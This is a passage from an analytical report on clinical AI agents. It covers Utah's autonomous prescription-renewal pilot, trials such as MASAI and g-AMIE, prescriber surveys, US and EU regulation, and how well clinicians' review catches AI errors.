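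Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. In phase two or three, that would move patients from physicians to the AI, giving it more autonomy without a change of phase. The physicians' earlier agreement with the AI would be weak evidence about these patients, because the AI used to refer them to physicians. Renewals for these patients should start again in phase one.

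#### The dispute over the pilot

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand and warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. It also noted that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't show whether phase two would be safe, because phase two removes the physician's review of every renewal. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

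In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in August the pilot was still in phase one. Utah has nonetheless widened the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the programme included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. According to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026), the pilots now extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has added outside evaluators.

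### A trial that varied the amount of human review

A hospital can also let an AI system set how much human attention each case gets. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one that used AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

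*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the other group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms (1.5% and 1.4%).

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, because finding more cancers isn't enough to show that the procedure is safe. Some of the cancers found may have been harmless, and the single reader may have missed others. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI procedure was no more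 than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

In this trial, the AI's score could remove the second reading without anyone approving that for the individual woman, which is A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, and at least one of them looked at every scan. The results therefore support letting an AI decide how many people review a case, but they don't show that it could safely read the low-risk scans alone.

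Screening also suits this approach better than chest pain does. Every woman gets the same examination, and a national cancer register can reveal missed cases later. Before copying the design, a clinic would need a similar way to find the heart attacks its agent missed.

### What prescribers would accept

In their survey of 136 US prescribers, LaRocco and colleagues also asked whether AI agents should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support depended on the drug and the patient.

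| Task | Support, patients without complex conditions | Support, medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low or high risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Even the task closest to Utah's pilot had the support of fewer than one prescriber in four.

LaRocco and colleagues then described a safeguard in which the agent stops and passes the case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without this safeguard. Some of them might still reject autonomous prescribing with the safeguard in place.

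The prescribers also compared the safety of two agents that could hand over cases with that of an agent that never did. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), they gave the calibrated agent an average of 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. They evidently thought a safeguard based on unreliable confidence was worse than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance.

No single party had majority support to set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with several kinds of members together received 59.5%, and AI companies received 5.3%. This supports not letting the vendor set the threshold alone, but it doesn't show how much a hospital's own clinical team should decide.

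#### Who is responsible for a bad outcome

Respondents next considered a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. They rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. On average, they gave organisations more responsibility than individuals in all four versions of the case.

The gap was smallest when the agent reported low confidence and handed the case to the clinician, who agreed with the agent. When the agent acted without handing over the case, respondents blamed organisations 0.29 points more if its confidence was high. Respondents assigned patients the least responsibility in every version, although the patients had consented to the agent's use.

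These answers suggest that clinicians will accept more responsibility when they have had a real chance to judge the case. The survey can't separate the effect of seeing the agent's confidence from the effect of receiving the case, because the two always changed together. It also measured opinions about responsibility, and courts might not share them.

In its agreement, Utah promises not to discipline a clinician whose name is on a renewal merely for relying on the AI, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, but the health law scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny the original tool received.

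The sample limits how far the survey's percentages apply elsewhere. Most respondents came from one hospital system. The researchers recruited them through email lists, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some bias toward negative answers. The respondents had also probably never worked with a prescribing agent, and experience could change their views in either direction.

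### Should a clinician answer for every decision?

The AMA maintains that physicians have to stay in the loop. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte asks whether anybody would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Under the AMA's framework, human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology remain physicians' duties as individual tasks change.

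*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a fuller argument by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and guidelines and trials often don't fit the patient's other illnesses or goals. Good care may therefore depart from the standard answer, and someone has to be accountable when it does. They also argue that a clinician who will see the patient again and bear the consequences weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

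For the woman with chest pain, this argument is strongest if she refuses to come in, because no probability can settle how much risk she should accept to stay at home with, say, a sick child. However, Parsons and Rodman consider a clinician's accountability real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision, and many hospitals would find that condition hard to meet. A clinician who approves 100 drafts an hour can be held legally liable but doesn't meet it.

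The opposing argument is that a clinician's involvement can make decisions worse. In a *JAMA* opinion piece, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. Owens reports that they predict superior autonomous AI will be ready for some real medical workflows by 2030, and warn that doctors may lose skills as they rely on AI.

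The best experimental support comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not. A radiologist who combined both sources correctly would have done better.

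Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless training or design can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

An invented example of 1,000 cases shows how dividing them can win.

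| Cases | Agent alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with the agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 where the agent is confident | 98% right | 92% right | 95% right |
| 300 where it is unsure | 70% right | 85% right | 80% right |

If the clinician decides every case with the agent's advice, 905 decisions are right. If the agent decides the first 700 alone and the clinician decides the other 300 without its advice, 941 are right. The clinician also has 700 fewer cases to read, which leaves more time for the difficult ones.

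This advantage disappears if the agent is confident in cases it gets wrong, as current models often are. Counting right answers also ignores how much harm each error does. In the first 700 cases, the agent alone makes 14 errors and the clinician with advice makes 35. If the agent's 14 were missed heart attacks and most of the 35 were unnecessary ECGs, leaving those cases to the agent would do more harm than having the clinician decide them with advice.

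*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, where the AI acts alone on some cases and supports clinicians on the rest. It suits decisions that come up often in similar form and have answers that can be checked, such as reading screening images. The argument for holding a clinician accountable is stronger where the right choice depends on what the patient wants. Chest pain involves both kinds of decision, so the hospital could let the agent order the ECG while a clinician decides with the woman what to do if she refuses it.

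When cases are divided between clinicians and the agent, a named clinician can still be accountable for the rule that determines which patients the agent handles, including the rule's limits and results. Parsons and Rodman would probably find this insufficient, because that clinician hasn't thought about the individual patient. But she has more influence over the agent's errors than a colleague who signs drafts without time to read them.

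### Current rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states regulate medical practice, and an agent that prescribes does not fit clearly under either. Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation, but only if it supports a health professional. An agent that recommends an ECG to a clinician might therefore be exempt, but one that tells the woman to stay at home would not be.

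The FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. LaRocco and colleagues read the guidance as placing autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and report that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states oversee, and wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

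H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies. A US hospital that operates in several states may therefore need to give an agent different levels of autonomy for the same action.

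The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. The manufacturer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The hospital must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

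The Act ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and doesn't require a clinician to approve every case. So the Act alone doesn't rule out A3, but a hospital must also comply with medical device and data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

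The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the date these duties would apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A hospital can prepare by deciding who on the night shift may stop the agent and checking that this person knows how.

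## Designing the clinician's review and testing whether it works

A hospital that wants a clinician to check the agent's work also has to decide when she checks it. Suppose the agent drafts a reply telling the woman with chest pain to treat it at home as reflux. A clinician could follow the whole chat as it happens, approve the reply before the agent sends it, have an hour to stop it, or read it a week later as part of a sample.

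BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Approval makes a named person responsible, but it protects patients only if the clinician notices mistakes and corrects them without adding new ones.

### Four forms of review

The table assumes 100 chats a day that last 15 minutes each, and a summary that takes three minutes to check. (The figures are illustrative.)

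| Form of review | Delay for the patient | Clinicians' time per day | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | None, once a clinician is free to watch | 25 hours | A harmful reply or a distressed patient, during the chat | Errors that show only when someone reads the whole case |
| Sign-off before release | Until a clinician reaches the draft | 5 hours | A wrong diagnosis or plan, before the patient sees it | Facts the agent never asked about |
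| Window for veto | The length of the window | Up to 5 hours | The same errors as sign-off, if someone looks in time | Everything nobody opens |
| Audit of 10% afterwards | None | Half an hour | Errors that keep recurring | Rare errors, and any harm already done |

Sign-off keeps the agent at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, while the other three let it act without approval for each message. With sign-off, the patient has to wait for a clinician to review the draft. If that doesn't happen until evening, a woman having a heart attack waits all day, so the agent has to move urgent cases to the front of the queue.

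If clinicians are too busy to review a reply, it still goes out under a veto, whereas sign-off holds it back. If clinicians open 70% of the drafts within the hour and catch 60% of the errors in those they open, the veto stops 42% of errors, compared with 60% for sign-off.

An audit can't help the patient whose case it examines, and it is slow to find errors. An error that happens once a week would take about ten weeks on average to turn up in a 10% sample. A hospital can combine the four, for example by requiring sign-off on advice to stay at home, letting clinicians veto an ECG booked for the next day, and auditing the agent's questions.

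### Live monitoring in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live monitoring with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent appointments chatted by text with AMIE, Google's agent for diagnostic conversations, up to five days before their visit. AMIE took a history and presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

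A physician, out of the patient's sight, watched every chat through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if anyone was at risk of immediate harm, if the conversation badly upset the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors or invented statements.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. AMIE may also have made smaller mistakes, which physicians could leave for the conversation afterwards. The patients were at lower risk than average, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

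AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis, as recorded in the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, in 90% of cases, and its top three contained it in 75%. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians could read its list before making their own diagnosis. Blinded evaluators rated the differentials of AMIE and the clinicians as about equally good, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

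This form of review would save no physician time if made permanent, since each chat occupied a physician from start to finish. It makes sense for an agent's first hundred patients, when nobody knows how the agent will behave with frightened or confused patients.

### Sign-off in the g-AMIE study

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a looser kind of live review. A general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from Mo, a chat agent run by the telehealth company Alan, and can edit replies or take over. This still requires a clinician to be free during the chat, whereas their own system, g-AMIE, separates the review from the chat so that a physician can review the case hours later.

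g-AMIE consists of three agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The dialogue agent takes a history, forms a differential, asks questions to test it, and then reads its summary back to the patient for correction. The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a plan for that patient, with up to three attempts per reply. The note agent writes up the case in the order doctors commonly use: what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

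The researchers designed the review screen with ten outpatient physicians, interviewing each for an hour. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Having the transcript beside the note matters because a well-written note can hide an omission. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to question that rating.

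#### What the physicians' review added

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of notes. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

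| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis right, as scored by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

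Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could cover five patients in the time three consultations take. The exact saving is uncertain because the two times come from separate studies.

The edits are more worrying because they improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). Independent physicians also judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios.

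Part of this decline may be statistical, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than the other groups' and so had more room to get worse. The raters may also have penalised edits that did no medical harm, since reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its differential. Some edits did help. Reviewers consistently corrected invented statements, and the follow-up recommendations improved.

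The reviewers also had no training for the task and couldn't question the patient, and a hospital could change both. A reviewer who doubts the agent's diagnosis but can't ask whether the pain comes on with effort has to guess, and her guess may be worse than the agent's. The study used text chats with actors, and all its authors work for Google's parent company, so a hospital should repeat the comparison with its own reviewers.

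### A veto on a transplant drug

Veto works best when a clinician can still undo most of the action after it has begun. *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, September 2025) reports on a treatment that allows this. In graft-versus-host disease, immune cells from a transplant donor attack the patient's body. The researchers deployed their algorithm, daGOAT, as a "conditional autonomous" agent that prescribes a preventive drug.

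In the trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, the dose of ruxolitinib depends on the risk that daGOAT predicts. High-risk patients receive 5 mg twice a day, moderate-risk patients receive 2.5 mg, and low-risk patients receive only the usual prevention. Treatment continues for at least 60 days after the transplant. If a patient's count of infection-fighting white cells falls dangerously low, clinicians can halve the dose or stop the drug.

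A clinician who objects on the third day can therefore prevent most of the treatment, but an objection then would come too late to correct the message telling the woman to stay at home.

The trial can't show whether clinicians' power to intervene improved the prescriptions. According to Veeva's *Prevention of severe acute graft versus host disease in adult patients*, it had a single group of 115 participants, so there were no patients whose doctors chose the dose alone. Syfrah (2026) lists a larger trial, with a target of 438 participants, that will test the drug in patients whom daGOAT places at intermediate or high risk. To find out whether vetoes improve prescriptions, researchers would have to record each one and have experts judge whether the clinician or the algorithm was right.

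### Which errors reviewers miss

All four forms of review depend on somebody noticing the error, and experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that clinicians often don't. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources as they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

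| | Correct advice | Three of six flawed | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, flawed advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses in the other cases by about 29 percentage points, twice the unadjusted gap of 14.4. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so a difference in how often they consulted it does not explain the drop.

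The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The flawed advice proposed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that the case did not include. Software could catch this kind of error before a clinician sees it by checking that every test mentioned in an answer is in the record.

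Wrong AI suggestions mislead inexperienced reviewers most, but they often mislead very experienced ones too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

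*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher. A hospital therefore can't assume that reviewers will take more care over a possible heart attack.

Evidence from real care suggests that whether an error gets corrected depends as much on the type of error as on the reviewer. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted 58 of the 117 discharge documents analysed. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

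A clinician who has just seen the child can spot an unsupported statement more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either phrase looks normal in a medical record. The agent could leave ambiguous abbreviations as they are, or mark the ones it expanded so that the clinician knows which to check.

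### When review does more good than harm

Reviewers reduce errors only if they fix more than they introduce. In the earlier invented example, review cut the errors in 1,000 outputs only from 40 to 35, because clinicians fixed 24 but spoiled 19 correct outputs. The general formula is

errors after review = errors × (1 − catch rate) + correct outputs × spoil rate

Here the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the clinician corrects, which is 24/40, or 60%. The spoil rate is the share of correct outputs she makes wrong, which is 19/960, or about 2%. If each check takes three minutes, reviewing the 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours, or ten hours for each of the net five errors avoided.

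Review reduces the number of errors when

spoil rate < catch rate × (errors ÷ correct outputs)

With these figures the limit is 0.6 × 40/960 = 2.5%, so a spoil rate of 2% is only just good enough. The limit also falls as the agent improves. In the next table, the reviewers stay the same and only the agent changes.

| Agent's errors in 1,000 | Fixed | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
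| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 40 | 24 | 19 | 35 |
| 20 | 12 | 19 | 27 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Once the agent's error rate drops below about 3.2%, these reviewers add more errors than they remove. A review that helps with the current agent could therefore do harm once the vendor supplies a better one, so the hospital has to measure both rates again at each major update.

Preventing bad edits can help more than catching more of the agent's errors. If the clinicians spoiled 5 correct outputs rather than 19, the number of remaining errors would fall to 21. To get the same result by catching more errors, they would have to raise their catch rate from 60% to 95%. To reduce bad edits, the interface can let clinicians change the wording freely but ask for a reason when they change a diagnosis, test or drug. The agent can then check that reason against the record and point out any conflict before the clinician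 signs.

The net effect of review also depends on how severe the errors are. Suppose one of the 24 fixed errors was a missed coronary syndrome with a harm of 100, and every other error has a harm of 1. The clinicians then removed harm worth 123 and added 19, so the review was clearly worthwhile. But if one of the 19 outputs they spoiled was a cancelled ECG for a woman with a coronary syndrome, they added 118, and the net benefit falls to 5. A hospital should calculate the net effect separately for the dangerous actions.

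Published results suggest that a clinician's review often improves an AI's output only slightly or makes it worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, summarised in the urgent-care journal JUCM, the notes physicians edited scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the model's unedited drafts and 4.03 for notes physicians wrote without a draft. Starting with a draft helped the physicians produce more complete notes, but their edits made the drafts slightly less complete.

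### Adding friction at risky steps

A deliberate extra step can make a clinician think before she approves something dangerous. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai et al., 2026) proposes an "AI Resident" that uses this idea. The agent would prepare low-risk, routine packages of work for a clinician to review, with each item linked to its source. It would add this "cognitive friction" at high-risk transitions and move quickly everywhere else.

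For the woman with chest pain, the clinician could order an ECG with one click. But before approving a message that tells the patient to stay at home, the clinician would have to select a finding that makes a heart problem unlikely, such as a normal ECG from that morning. A clinician who can't find one would discover for herself that the advice is unsupported. A checkbox saying "I have reviewed this message" would be weaker, because the clinician could tick it without reading anything.

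The time this step takes depends on which outputs the hospital adds it to. Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians approve 500 outputs a day. A ten-second step on every output would take 83 minutes a day, while a 40-second step on only the riskiest 25 would take about 17. If one of those 25 were wrong each day, and the 40-second step raised the share of these errors that clinicians catch from 60% to 80%, it would prevent one error every five days on average. Clinicians would spend about 83 minutes on the step over those five days, which seems worthwhile to prevent a missed heart attack but not a misspelled address.

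Friction also becomes less effective as clinicians get used to it. Clinicians at Penda Health clicked through red alerts until managers started coaching them, and a clinician who selects "normal ECG" 20 times a week may begin to do it by habit. The system could require her to open the ECG, which would be harder to do without thinking but would take longer.

Zhai and colleagues argue for this design but don't test it, and results for similar ideas are mixed. The traffic-light cues described earlier raised physicians' scores. However, Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. A hospital should compare how often clinicians catch errors with and without the extra step before making it permanent.

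### A test plan for the review

The share of outputs that clinicians accept, a figure many hospitals will already have, is almost useless as a measure of safety. In the g-AMIE study, reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages and 93.3% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although the leading diagnosis was right 81.7% of the time in one group and 63.3% in the other. Or suppose two clinicians each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each reject 50. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, even if one rejects all 50 wrong outputs while the other rejects 50 at random and catches two or three of the errors.

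#### Inserted errors and review time

The most direct test of review is to insert known errors into the agent's work and count how many of them reviewers catch. The hospital can put replayed cases from past patients into the clinician's queue, some with an inserted error and some without. It should tell clinicians beforehand that this will happen, and the software must block any order or message from a test case. Cases without an inserted error are just as important, because they show how often clinicians change correct work and make it wrong.

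The inserted errors should resemble the agent's own mistakes. If the hospital inserts only absurd drug doses, reviewers will catch them easily but learn little. A useful set for chest pain would include a missing diagnosis, a test result from the wrong date, a wrongly expanded abbreviation and a plan that omits the ECG. Few cases should contain an inserted error, since a reviewer who finds one in every third case will read more suspiciously than usual.

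A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 inserted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

The software can also record how long each review takes. A 300-word note takes about 75 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a clinician who approves it in eight seconds hasn't read it. A long review is weaker evidence that she read the note, because she may have left the screen open while she answered the phone.

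#### Blinded judgement of overrides

Experts then judge the clinicians' overrides, using the same blinded comparison that checks corrections before the agent learns from them. Two experts should judge each case independently, because experts can disagree even on a narrow question. When Vedadi and colleagues had three raters label whether each turn of earlier AI conversations contained individual medical advice, the raters agreed on 80% of turns.

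The experts may recognise the agent's version by its length; g-AMIE's notes, for example, were long. Style affects answers to specific questions, such as "Would this plan delay treatment of a heart attack?", less than it affects ratings of overall quality.

The test should also match how clinicians will use the agent. Sivaraman and colleagues note that advice that seems useful in an experiment may be superfluous in practice if it appears after the clinician has entered her order. They suggest having clinicians write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. Bihorac would ask the vendor for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and would then watch what happens when they disagree.

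#### Workload and experience

An average catch rate can hide the conditions in which review fails. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that automation bias is a particular danger under time pressure and high workload, which is also when hospitals most want the agent's help. Here are invented results for 120 inserted errors, 30 in each cell.

| Reviewer | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
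| Experienced clinician | 24 caught (80%) | 18 caught (60%) |
| Junior clinician | 21 caught (70%) | 9 caught (30%) |

Junior clinicians on busy shifts missed 70% of the errors, even though reviewers overall caught 72 of 120 (60%), a rate that might satisfy a hospital committee. The hospital could send the riskiest drafts to experienced colleagues during busy shifts, or limit how many drafts a junior clinician has to approve in an hour.

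#### Patient outcomes

Catching more errors should help patients, but only measuring patient outcomes can confirm that. The trial in the children's emergency department found no difference in how well families understood the discharge information, and raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But only 58 of those records were drafted by AI, so the true rate of such discrepancies in AI-drafted records could still be about 5%.

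A hospital could test whether sign-off is safer than a veto by randomly assigning clinics or weeks to each and comparing patients' outcomes. Because serious harm is rare, the trial would have to be large. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed coronary syndromes from 1% to 0.5% of patients, and randomising whole clinics or weeks would take more. Several hospitals could run such a trial together. A single hospital can still follow up every patient the agent and its reviewer sent home, including those who later went to another emergency department.
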